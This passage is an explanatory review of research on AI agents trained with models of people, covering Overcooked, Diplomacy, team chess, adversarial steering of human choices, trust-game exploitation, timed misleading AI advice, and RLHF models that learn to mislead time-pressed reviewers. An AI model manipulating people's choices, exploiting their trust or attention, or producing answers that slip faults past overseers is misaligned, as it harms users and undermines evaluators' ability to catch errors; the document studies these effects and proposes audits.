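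These positions correspond to the speculative choices discussed earlier, which self-play neither encourages nor discourages. An engine trained against people, or a good imitation of them, could learn to prefer the positions in which its opponents do worse. The reward would usually be small, around two points in a hundred, and the engine would need very many games to detect it.

Park found the skews separately in blitz games and in longer rapid games, so they are not just a product of blitz. The slowest category had too few games to tell. Players on the disadvantaged side also took longer over their moves, spending 67% more time than players on the favoured side in the positions with the largest reliable skews. Skew and thinking time were about as strongly related at every speed, which suggests that something about these positions slows one side down even when there is no hurry.

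The cause could be preparation. A player who has studied a line replies quickly and scores well, while an opponent seeing it for the first time has to think. If so, the advantage comes from the players who choose the line, and an engine that steered into it would gain only by being better prepared than its opponent. Park's data can't distinguish this from a real difference in difficulty. Park has registered a follow-up experiment that assigns players to the two sides at random, so that players who know a line can't choose when to play it.

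## Does training with a model of people teach an agent to help them or to exploit them?

In human-aware training, an agent's partner or opponent is a model of human behavior or a real person. Leela's developers used it to make the odds bots better at beating people. Other researchers have used much the same methods to make agents better teammates.

### Cooking with an imitation of a person

In the best-known experiment, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested agents in five kitchens from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share each kitchen, which is laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it, and each delivery earns the team 20 points. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks block each other's way, and in one, neither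 cook can make and deliver a soup alone.

For each kitchen, the researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of people and split them in half. They trained a human model on each half by behaviour cloning, which means teaching a network to predict what a person would do in each situation. One model was the agent's training partner, and the other stood in for a person in the tests. Both models were crude and sometimes got stuck walking into their partner, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

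The researchers trained the human-aware agent by reinforcement learning, with the first model as its partner. In most kitchens, an agent trained this way from scratch let the model make all the soup and never learned to cook well. So in four of the five kitchens, the researchers first paired the agent with a copy of itself, then gradually replaced the copy with the model. For comparison, they trained one agent entirely by self-play and another in a small population of agents that played with one another.

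The two comparison agents scored very well with their usual partners but much worse with the test model, where they struggled even to match a simple imitation of a person. The human-aware agent did far better, though not as well as an agent trained with the test model itself.

One planning program computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks at every step and carried out its own part. It worked very well with a copy of itself but badly with the test model, largely because it planned for a partner that moves optimally, and people move much more slowly.

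Slowness would not have hurt a competitive agent in the same way. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a competitive agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. The minimax guarantee ensures that this agent gets no fewer than 3 points, whatever its opponent does. The agent in the cooperative version has no such guarantee, and it gets 1 point instead of the 8 it aimed for when its partner makes a mistake.

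Each of 60 people then played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than with the test model. For this analysis, the researchers removed 41 games, including many in which the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06).

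Carroll and colleagues suspect the effect was weaker because people adapt. In the smallest kitchen, the comparison agents always delivered soup by the same route, even when someone was standing in it. People learned to step aside, which the test model could not do. This mainly helped the comparison agents because their behavior was more rigid.

The human-aware agent's advantage also seems to have come from adapting to people. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. The human-aware agent used both. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the comparison agents stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The human-aware agent stuck to the shorter route when fetching soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions. The researchers noticed these patterns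 by watching games and describe their account as speculation.

Most of these failures have little to do with human limits. A person who walks clockwise moves differently from the agent's copy of itself, but isn't slow or forgetful. The experiment shows that self-play can miss good ways of working with people, but only the planner's trouble with slow partners clearly involves a human limit.

### Allies and enemies in Diplomacy

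Players in Diplomacy cooperate and compete in the same game, so an agent can use a model of people for both. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 of its 34 supply centres wins. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A player can support someone else's attack, but the support order must match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they have to coordinate through their moves. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all the players' squared counts. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

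In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. They first tested it in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top players, or 78% after a correction for luck, even though they could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand.

In seven-player games, DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, which was no better than average. It scored 22.8% against six copies of a weaker imitation of human players, but SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents. When Bakhtin and colleagues put one SearchBot against six copies of DORA, SearchBot scored only 1.1%.

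DORA had trouble with another DORA's habits as well as with human ones. The researchers trained a second version from a different random start, and each version scored between 3% and 8% when playing against six copies of the other. Each had apparently settled on its own conventions, such as which unit attacks and which supports.

A year later, Bakhtin and colleagues built Diplodocus, which keeps self-play close to human conventions. They first trained a network to imitate human players and kept it fixed. On each turn, Diplodocus looks for policies that maximise

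average score − λ · *D*(π, τ),

where π is a player's policy, τ is the imitation, and *D* is a measure of how far apart they are, called the KL divergence. The number λ sets how strongly the search holds a player to human habits. Once the search has settled, the probability of each action *a* is proportional to

τ(*a*) · e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where *Q*(*a*) is the action's estimated score.

Suppose people choose one order 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rarer order is worth 0.02 more. With λ = 0.1, the search picks the rarer order 12% of the time, slightly more often than people do. With λ = 0.01, it picks that order 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.0001, almost always.

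Diplodocus treats every player as a mixture of types, with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, so it expects the others to play somewhat like people. After the first turn, it chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, which keeps it close to its best reply. Imitation of human play also constrained its training, so it learned to evaluate positions assuming that the game would continue in a human-like way. DORA's play became less human-like as training went on, while the more strongly constrained version of Diplodocus continued to predict human moves well.

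The researchers then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that one player was a program, but not which. Four agents played 50 games each:

| Agent | How it trained | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, held closely to human habits | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, held more loosely | 26% | 3 |
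| BRBot | As a best response to the imitation | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human games | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are three or four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. Both versions of Diplodocus were clearly ahead of DORA.

BRBot comes closest to pure exploitation of a human model, because it learned to do as well as possible against a fixed imitation of human players. In games among programs it scored 18%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Bakhtin and colleagues think an agent trained this way relies too much on bad moves that the imitation makes more often than people do.

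Three experts reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and all three said a version of Diplodocus was the one they would most like to cooperate with. The tournament results can't show whether Diplodocus's score came from useful alliances, attacks on people who defended badly, or both.

### Is it the human model or the variety?

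Games played by humans are expensive to collect, so many later researchers trained agents with a varied pool of programs instead, usually programs that all try to maximise the official score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows how this method can fail. In one Overcooked kitchen, tomatoes are much further away than onions, so every program in the pool made onion soup. An agent trained with that pool put onions in a pot that its partner was filling with tomatoes, which ruined the soup.

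Yu and colleagues gave half the pool hidden preferences, in the form of random rewards or penalties for events such as picking up an ingredient. The final agent still learned to maximise the official score, but with partners that had different rewards. With a scripted partner that only added tomatoes, it averaged 278 points, while agents trained with ordinary pools averaged 16 to 23. The gains were smaller with 60 volunteers. The agent averaged 383 points in a kitchen with many kinds of orders, compared with 317 to 324 for the others, but scores differed little in the two simplest kitchens.

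They also proved that for any partner who doesn't adapt and whose choices depend only on the current state of the game, some hidden reward can explain that partner's behavior. The proof covers many preferences and some weaknesses. But a tired or forgetful person may act differently when the same situation comes up again, so it covers them only if the state also records how tired they are or what they have forgotten.

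Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, questioned whether the original Overcooked game tests coordination. They trained ten agents separately by self-play. In the most difficult kitchen, the agents averaged 163 points when paired with their own copies and 59 when paired with one another. The researchers then changed the training so that games began from situations that had come up when different agents played together, although each agent still trained only with its copy. The averages rose to 184 with copies and 140 with other agents. Most of the original failure therefore came from unfamiliar situations, such as a partner arriving at the pot a little later than usual, rather than from incompatible plans.

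Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for their own results. An erratic human model leads an agent into many unusual situations, which might help whether or not the model resembles a person. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because training in a population should have had the same benefit and didn't. The results of Gessler and colleagues make it more plausible, but they come from pairs of programs, not games with people.

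Gessler and colleagues also designed harder kitchens in which only one cook may be able to see the recipe. Starting agents in unfamiliar situations during training helped much less there. In one kitchen, agents trained this way averaged 156 points with copies of themselves and −17 with other agents, because they had invented private signals for the recipe.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the partners and the kitchens together. They first trained several partners by self-play across thousands of randomly generated kitchens and saved each one early, midway and late in training. The final agent learned to work with all these versions in changing kitchens. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like after the next step, which requires some ability to anticipate the partner.

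Seventy-three people each played in one of two kitchens with six agents. The new agent scored highest on average, and people rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five agents had trained in exactly those kitchens. Its training used no human data, so an agent can learn to work well with people without a human model, at least in this simple game.

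The agent had nevertheless learned to judge how capable its partner was. Zhang and colleagues could estimate from its internal state whether a partner came from early or late in training, and the estimate became more accurate as the game went on. When the partners were people, the same estimate loosely matched their self-reported experience with Overcooked.

The agent also acted on this information. In one situation, the nearer of two pots needed two more onions to complete a soup, and the farther pot needed one. With a skilled partner, the agent usually put its onion in the nearer pot, which the partner was likely to finish filling. With a poor partner, it was more likely to walk to the farther pot and finish that soup itself.

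### The same knowledge with a different reward

If an agent estimates that someone is likely to leave a job unfinished, it can use that estimate to help them by finishing the job or, as an opponent, to attack before they return to it. The agent's reward determines which it does.

A human model gives the probability *h*(*b* | *a*) that a person will respond with *b* when the agent does *a*. A human-aware agent chooses the action that maximises

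Σ *h*(*b* | *a*) · *r*(*a*, *b*),

where the sum runs over the person's possible responses and *r* is the agent's reward. If *r* is the person's own score, the agent helps. If *r* is the negative of that score, the agent exploits. The human model *h* is the same in both cases.

In the earlier examples, the reminder and the trap were each worth *q* − 0.1, where *q* is the chance that the person slips, by forgetting the task or overlooking the trap. Suppose that half of all people never slip and the other half slip 40% of the time. An agent that can't tell the two groups apart gains 0.1 on average by always acting. An agent that can tell them apart acts only with the second group and gains 0.15 on average. The information is therefore worth 0.05 to both a helper and an opponent.

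In practice, helping people and exploiting them differ more than this suggests. A helper has to know what the person wants, which was the problem with the tomatoes, whereas an opponent in a zero-sum game already knows that the person wants to win. People also respond differently once they notice what the agent is doing. The Overcooked players moved out of a poor partner's way, which made it more useful, but people who keep falling for a trick in chess learn to watch for it. A human model may therefore go out of date faster when an agent uses it against people.

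A shared score doesn't guarantee that an agent will help, either. The early Overcooked agents that left all the cooking to the human model would have scored higher by joining in, so they had failed to learn a better policy. But if the agent had also been penalized for working, and that penalty wasn't counted in the team's score, doing nothing could have been its best policy with a partner willing to do the work.

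### Helping and tricking in team chess

Team chess lets researchers measure helping and exploiting in the same game. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024), each side had a strong "senior" engine and a weak "junior". A coin flip before every move decided which of the two would play it, and they could not consult each other. A senior could help its junior by leaving it positions that were easy to play, and could exploit the opposing junior by creating positions in which it was likely to make a mistake.

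Both juniors were versions of Maia that imitate players rated about 1,100, who are weaker than roughly 80% of players on Lichess. The senior on one side was Leela. On the other it was one of three agents designed for this format:

- The tree agent added search to Maia, so it expected everyone to play like a weak person.
- The attuned agent was a version of Leela that the researchers retrained on 10,000 team games.
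- The expector agent considered five candidate moves. It worked out how the next two half-moves might go for every possible result of the coin flips, and picked the move with the best average chance of winning.

Teams led by these agents scored between 55% and 66.5% against the team led by Leela, but in ordinary chess none of the agents scored more than 14% against Leela. They won the team games because of their effect on the juniors.

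Hamade and colleagues measured that effect by how much each junior's moves reduced its team's chance of winning. They compared the opposing junior's moves right after the senior's turn with its moves right after the turn of the senior's own junior. When the senior was the expector, the opposing junior lost 1.38 percentage points more per move after the senior's turn, which the researchers call tricking. Leela had no such effect. The expector also helped its own junior. When the opposing senior had just moved, the junior lost 1.88 points less per move if the expector, rather than the junior itself, had made the team's previous move. When the opposing junior had just moved, the difference was 0.61 points. The attuned agent tricked the opposing junior slightly but didn't measurably help its own junior in the immediate term, although its team would have benefited from both.

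The researchers then built one expector that could only trick and one that could only help. The first looked one half-move ahead, so it considered the opponents' reply but not its own junior's next move. The second assumed that Leela would always make the opponents' reply, so it had no reason to set traps for the opposing junior.

| Expector | Score against Leela's team |
|---|---|
| Tricking only | 62.5% |
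| Helping only | 57.0% |
| Both | 66.5% |

Tricking alone produced about three-quarters of the full agent's advantage over an even score, and helping alone produced about two-fifths. These shares add up to more than 100% because the two effects overlap.

The comparison favours tricking, because a trap can work on the next move, while help must still be useful after the opponents reply. The balance could be different in a task that gives people more time to benefit from help. But a model of weak players and a reward for winning were enough to make the full expector trick one junior and help the other, even though nobody designed it to prefer traps.

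Tricking also seems to have mattered in a second format, hand and brain, in which the senior names a type of piece and the junior chooses a move with it. The tree agent did best, with 60%, even though its instructions made its own junior play slightly worse than the junior would have alone. When the tree agent made the junior switch to the agent's chosen move, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 when Leela did the same.

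Traps can backfire when people play better than the model predicts. When the researchers used juniors that imitate players rated 1,900, the score of the tree agent designed for weaker juniors fell from 56.5% to 41.5% in the coin-flip format. Agents designed for the stronger juniors still scored above 50% with the weaker ones. Hamade and colleagues suspect that agents designed for weaker juniors took more risks to exploit weak players, while those designed for stronger juniors missed some chances but lost little.

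The pattern of mistakes matters as well as their number. With a junior made by weakening Stockfish to about the strength of the weaker Maia, the expector designed for Maia scored only 44%. It did better with models of 23 individual Lichess players, reaching a median score of 53.3% while using only the general Maia nearest to each player's rating. The juniors in all these games were programs playing without time pressure, and many of their mistakes may reflect what weak players don't know. The scores therefore don't show how much an agent could gain from a person's slowness or fatigue, whether by helping the person or by tricking them.

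## Can a learning system find weaknesses in human attention and memory?

People's weaknesses in rock-paper-scissors, unlike those of weak chess players, don't come from a lack of knowledge. Equilibrium play means throwing the three shapes equally often, regardless of earlier rounds. People find this hard because they remember recent rounds and react to them. They tend to repeat a winning throw and, even more often, to change a losing one.

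Suppose that after a certain result in rock-paper-scissors, a person throws rock 40% of the time and the other two shapes 30% each. The best response is paper, which wins 40% of these rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.10 points per round. An equilibrium agent forgoes this gain, which also takes many rounds to detect. Over 100 such rounds, the average gain is 10 points, while luck alone typically moves the total by about 8 in either direction.

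Experiments have produced mixed evidence on how predictable people are. Earlier studies had found that people react to wins and losses even in games where doing so lowers their winnings. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, ran two experiments in which 40 people each played rock, paper, scissors against computer programs in blocks of 90 rounds. Against a program that threw at random, the participants as a group did not react to wins and losses in this way. However, they slightly favoured rock, throwing it nearly 36% of the time in the second experiment. An opponent who always threw paper would have gained 0.04 per round.

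The group average hides differences between people, because those who repeat a winning throw cancel out those who switch after a win. Sundvall and Dyson ran nine statistical tests on each person's throws, and depending on the condition, only 7 to 11 of the 40 people showed no bias on any test. If everyone had thrown at random, about 25 people would have shown none. An agent that adapts to each opponent could therefore still find biases to exploit.

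People can exploit patterns too. In other blocks, the program followed a simple rule in 70% of rounds. The best response to it would have won about 80% of rounds and lost 10%, for an average score (wins minus losses) of 0.70 per round. Participants averaged 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second, and more than three-quarters of them beat chance in at least one block. If an agent always threw paper to exploit a preference for rock, its opponents would soon switch to scissors.

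### Training an adversary on a model of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) automated the search for such weaknesses. They first collected people's choices in the ordinary version of a task and trained a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of earlier rounds, to predict each next choice. Then they froze this model of human choices, trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning, and tested the adversary on new people.

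This is victim-play against a model of the victim, much as Leela was trained to give odds by playing against imitations of chess players. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, too many for real people. Dezfouli and colleagues limited the human models to at most ten units to reduce the risk of wild predictions in situations that the ordinary task had never produced.

| Task | Adversary's aim | People behind the model | New people tested | Result |
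|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Make people prefer one square | 484 | 157 | 70% chose it, against 50% for even choice |
| Pressing a key or holding back | Cause errors | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 in random order |
| Trust game | Earn as much as possible | 232 | 209 | Earned more than random repayment did |
| Trust game | Equalise the two players' earnings | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap than with random repayment |

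### Steering a choice between two squares

The first task mainly concerns memory. A person chose between two squares 100 times, and after each choice saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the task and required each square to receive exactly 25 rewards, so that the adversary's problem would not be trivial.

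Simulations against the human model showed how the adversary got around this rule. In one, it began with a run of rewards on the target square. Once the simulated person was choosing that square regularly, the adversary used up the other square's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose it. It also rewarded the target less often, which saved rewards for later, and raised the rate again when the person started choosing the other square. Another simulated person tended to return to the target straight after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary placed the other square's rewards in those rounds.

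A person in this task must rely on their memory of earlier results. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) found that successful models of human reward learning need flexible memory that can track a rich record of the past. The adversary influences people through what they remember, but its tactics may not depend on the limits of memory. People never see what the square they didn't choose would have paid, so even someone who remembered the whole session perfectly would have the same misleading evidence.

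Results with Q-learning, a simple learning program, support this doubt. The program keeps a running estimate of how much reward each option gives and favours the option with the higher estimate. An adversary trained against a model of Q-learners made them choose the target option 73.4% of the time, slightly more often than people did. An adversary seems able to steer any learner that relies on the rewards it has received.

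The tactics themselves were more specific to the learner they were trained on. The adversary trained on the human model got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained on Q-learners got the human model to choose it 58.1% of the time. Dan and Loewenstein had seen the same thing in simulations. A fixed schedule designed for a Q-learner produced 64% target choices, while one designed for a different model of choice produced 53%, less than the 55% they got by putting all the target's rewards first and the other square's last.

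Researchers could isolate the role of memory by giving half the participants a written record of every result so far. If those participants chose the target less often than the rest, the difference would measure how much the adversary gained from people forgetting.

A handwritten rule can also steer people this well. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) wrote one that reached 69.8% in the same task with 262 people. They reasoned that regular patterns attract people, so their rule rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If the person tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. On average, participants earned no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices most evenly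 collected 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the others.

This handwritten rule produced a stronger preference than any other entry in a competition that Dan and Loewenstein had launched. The organisers nevertheless concluded, in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), that quantitative models of choice were the most successful method. The disagreement may arise because the competition had separate tracks for schedules fixed in advance and schedules that respond to the player, and the handwritten rule was in the second track.

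### Lapses of attention

The second task involved attention. People saw 350 shapes, one at a time, and had to press the space bar for a common shape but not for a rare one, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and, unlike the adversary in the first task, received no information about the person's responses.

The adversary put more of the rare shapes toward the end, because people in the training data were more likely to press a key by mistake later in the session. It still spread them out, since people might stay alert through a short cluster. The adversary had learned to exploit something like the decline in vigilance that Mackworth measured with a clock hand, though it was trained only on records of key presses.

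An adversary could not have learned this strategy by training against a program that never lapses. Such a program makes no errors whatever the order, so every order would have earned the adversary the same reward. Similarly, in chess self-play, two moves that both lead to a draw earn the same reward.

The effect was modest, about two extra errors per person, and its size is uncertain. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded everyone who made 32 or more errors, who were probably the least attentive. The comparison group also seems to have been the earlier participants whose data trained the model. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to face the adversary, and part of the difference could come from who was recruited for each group. However, an adversary that could observe each person's responses might have caused more errors.

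### Trust over ten rounds

The trust game has less to do with limits on attention or memory. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and gives some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. The adversary played the trustee and could return none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the tripled amount. People generally invested more after a generous repayment.

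The selfish adversary repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage them.

The fair adversary, trained on the same human model, also began by building trust. If the investor hands over *x* units, the investor keeps 20 − *x* and the trustee receives 3*x*, so the two can finish with equal amounts only if *x* is at least 5. For an investment of 10, the fair adversary typically returned about 30%, which left each player with roughly 20 units. Both adversaries learned to encourage investment, but who benefited depended on each adversary's reward.

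Self-play between two selfish agents would probably not have discovered either strategy. A selfish trustee repays nothing in the last round, so the investor should hand over nothing then. The trustee therefore has no reason to repay in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In equilibrium nobody invests, and the trustee earns nothing. An agent that had learned only this would miss the money that people are willing to entrust to it. It would be failing to exploit their trust rather than a limit on their memory, because even an investor who remembered every repayment perfectly couldn't know when the repayments would stop.

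### Can anyone detect the steering?

*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 conference paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, examines how such adversaries change behaviour in the two-square and key-press tasks. The researchers modelled people with a four-unit network, small enough to chart in full. They then looked for its fixed points, the levels of preference at which the model settles if the same event keeps happening.

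In the two-square task, the fixed point for choosing one particular square and getting nothing rose from −0.24 to 1.11. If these values are log-odds of choosing that square, the probability rose from 44% to 75%. People facing the adversary seem to have kept preferring a square while it wasn't being rewarded, which fits the tactic of rewarding the target only occasionally. In one version of the paper's abstract, George and colleagues say that the adversary reshapes the entire pattern of human choice, while in another they say that it changes only specific components. People's response to rewards did not change measurably, which fits the second description better.

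The adversary could influence some people more easily than others, and their fixed points under ordinary conditions predicted this fairly well, with a correlation of −0.60. The roughly 36% who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options.

George and colleagues propose an audit based on these findings. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's activity log and flag users whose fixed points had drifted outside the natural range. The audit would need to rule out innocent causes, since preferences drift when one option really improves. The shift could also reflect the reward schedule as much as the person. Returning users to ordinary rewards and checking whether their fixed points recovered would help separate the two influences.

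### Choosing when to be wrong

An AI system that gives advice cannot usually hand out rewards, but it can affect a person's decisions through the timing of its errors. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated an attacker who corrupts an AI system's advice on some of ten successive tasks. No people took part. The simulated person follows the advice as long as their trust, *r*, is at or above a threshold. After each task, trust becomes

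α*r* + (1 − α)*d*,

where *d* is how well the AI seemed to perform and α is the weight given to the past.

Suppose a person working through ten tasks errs on 10% of them when working alone, the AI errs on 20% when it isn't attacked, and one attack is enough to destroy the person's trust in the AI. An attack on the first task causes one certain error, and the person does the other nine tasks alone, so the overall error rate is (1 + 9 × 0.1)/10, or 19%. If the attacker waits until the last task, the person follows the AI on the first nine, and the rate is (1 + 9 × 0.2)/10, or 28%.

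The entire difference comes from the AI's ordinary mistakes, which a trusting person accepts. Waiting does more harm only because the person is more accurate than the AI. If the AI normally erred on 5% of tasks, an early attack would do more harm, because the person would stop relying on an AI more accurate than they are. The error rate would be 19% with an early attack and 14.5% with a late one.

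Fan and colleagues found that two attacks work best on the first and last tasks, because good advice in between lets trust recover. If the person works alone for three tasks before trusting the AI again, attacking the first and last tasks produces an error rate of 33%, compared with 27% for the last two tasks and 19% for the first two. In the main simulation, more than two attacks brought no further gain because the simulated person increasingly ignored the AI's advice.

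These results depend heavily on the assumed rule for trust. In one simulation, trust starts at 0.8, α is 0.8 and an attack sets *d* to 0.3, so one attack lowers trust to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. This is exactly the threshold for following the AI, so a slight change in any of these numbers would determine whether the person still follows it after one attack. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that real people's reliance on AI varies far more than their model allows.

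Some evidence comes from real people. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 university students in teams of three. Each team answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant and divided points among its members and the AI according to whose answers they trusted. For ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. In the rest, it used a model of the team's trust to decide when to mislead them. The AI harmed the teams' performance with both models tested, one based on a psychological theory and one learned from data. The students also gave the AI's answers fewer points as its failures mounted, which agrees with the basic assumption in Fan and colleagues' simulation.

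The data-driven model summarised the team's answers from only the last five rounds. Musaffar and colleagues chose this window partly because of research on working memory and partly to make the computation manageable. The data-driven model predicted the students' trust better than the psychological model did, which would make sense if people mostly judge by recent events. But the experiment compared teams' scores before and during the attack, not teams with and without a record of earlier rounds, so it can't show how much of the harm came from forgetting.

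### From laboratory tasks to long interactions

All these tasks are short, simple and almost free of consequences. Dezfouli and colleagues paid participants 40 cents plus small bonuses. A person signing a contract or choosing a treatment has much more reason to concentrate. The laboratory adversaries also had unusual power. In the two-square task, the adversary controlled every reward, and people had no other source of information. In a longer interaction, people can check other sources, ask a friend or leave.

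Meaning should also affect memory. A sequence of smiling and sad faces gives people little to organise, while events in a conversation connect to things they already know and are easier to group into chunks. A weakness in remembering the faces may therefore shrink when the material makes sense. A long interaction gives the system other opportunities to exploit people, because they have time to tire and it can learn more about each person. Sessions of 100 choices or 350 key presses are too short to measure either effect.

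The laboratory results show that an adversary needs surprisingly little data. Records from a few hundred people were enough to build each human model, and most of the adversary's success carried over to new people. In the two-square task, the model chose the target 76.4% of the time and people chose it 70% of the time. But that model only had to predict a choice between two options. A model of how someone responds to a long argument has to predict much more, and simulated users may not be accurate enough for that.

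Research on nudges suggests that the effects could be much smaller outside the laboratory. A nudge is a subtle change to how a choice appears, such as making one option the default. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that estimated the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14, after correcting for the tendency of failed studies to go unpublished. Their own rule had an effect of 1.16 in the two-square task. They argue that a better design could achieve even more, since they chose several details of the rule arbitrarily. A system that adapts to each user over months might have an effect anywhere between these figures, because most nudges treat everyone alike and the laboratory task lasted only 100 choices.

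## Does a strong AI overseer prevent exploits that work on human evaluators?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. People rate or compare a sample of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The reward model is a human model, which training needs because people could never rate every answer. If the raters were too hurried or tired to notice certain errors, the reward model learns to ignore those errors too, so training does not penalize them.

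In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model, the judge, scores the answers. The judge doesn't get tired, so it can read the hundredth answer as carefully as the first. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that machine labels can be brittle or exploitable, while human labels are expensive.

### When a fault pays

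Suppose that a fault in an answer earns the agent 1 if the overseer misses it and costs 4 if the overseer catches it, while a sound answer scores 0. If *d* is the chance of detection, the fault is worth on average

(1 − *d*) − 4*d* = 1 − 5*d*.

Training reinforces the fault only when *d* is below 0.2. The calculation is the same as for the chess trap, with the overseer replacing the opponent.

An AI overseer and a hurried person may differ greatly in which faults they catch:

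| Fault | AI catches | Person catches | Value under the AI | Value under the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip buried in a long answer | 90% | 10% | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| Nonsense that happens to convince the AI | 10% | 90% | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Subtle flaw that both usually miss | 10% | 10% | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Training under the AI overseer suppresses the buried slip but reinforces the nonsense, while training under a hurried person does the opposite. Suppose training continues until the agent always commits the rewarded faults and no others. A hurried person then reviews 1,000 of its answers, each of which could contain all three faults. If the agent trained under the AI, the person misses the nonsense in 100 answers and the subtle flaw in 900. If it trained under hurried people, the person misses the buried slip in 900 answers and the subtle flaw in 900. The AI overseer cuts missed faults from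 1,800 to 1,000, but only because the example gives it just one blind spot of its own. With ten such blind spots, the total would be 1,900.

Two overseers can do better than one if either can reject an answer. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch the buried slip and the nonsense 91% of the time, and the subtle flaw 19% of the time, just below the threshold. Raising the penalty from 4 to 5 would lower the threshold to about 17%, so the subtle flaw would no longer be worthwhile either. But a higher penalty would also fall on sound answers that overseers sometimes reject, which the example leaves out.

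It also treats detection rates as fixed. In practice, an agent can learn versions of a fault that the overseer catches less often.

### Reviewers with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how well people could spot a model's mistakes before and after RLHF. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In a programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a given problem. People working without a time limit had established the correct reading answers and written the tests that a correct program must pass.

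For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, a pilot study had found that reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests for each problem. This crude proxy had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

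The reviewers did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

| Training | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
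| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column shows the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. That share rose by 24.1 percentage points in reading and 18.3 in programming, the study's best-known results. These increases measure how much more convincing the wrong answers became. They don't mean that users would accept 24 more wrong answers in every hundred they read.

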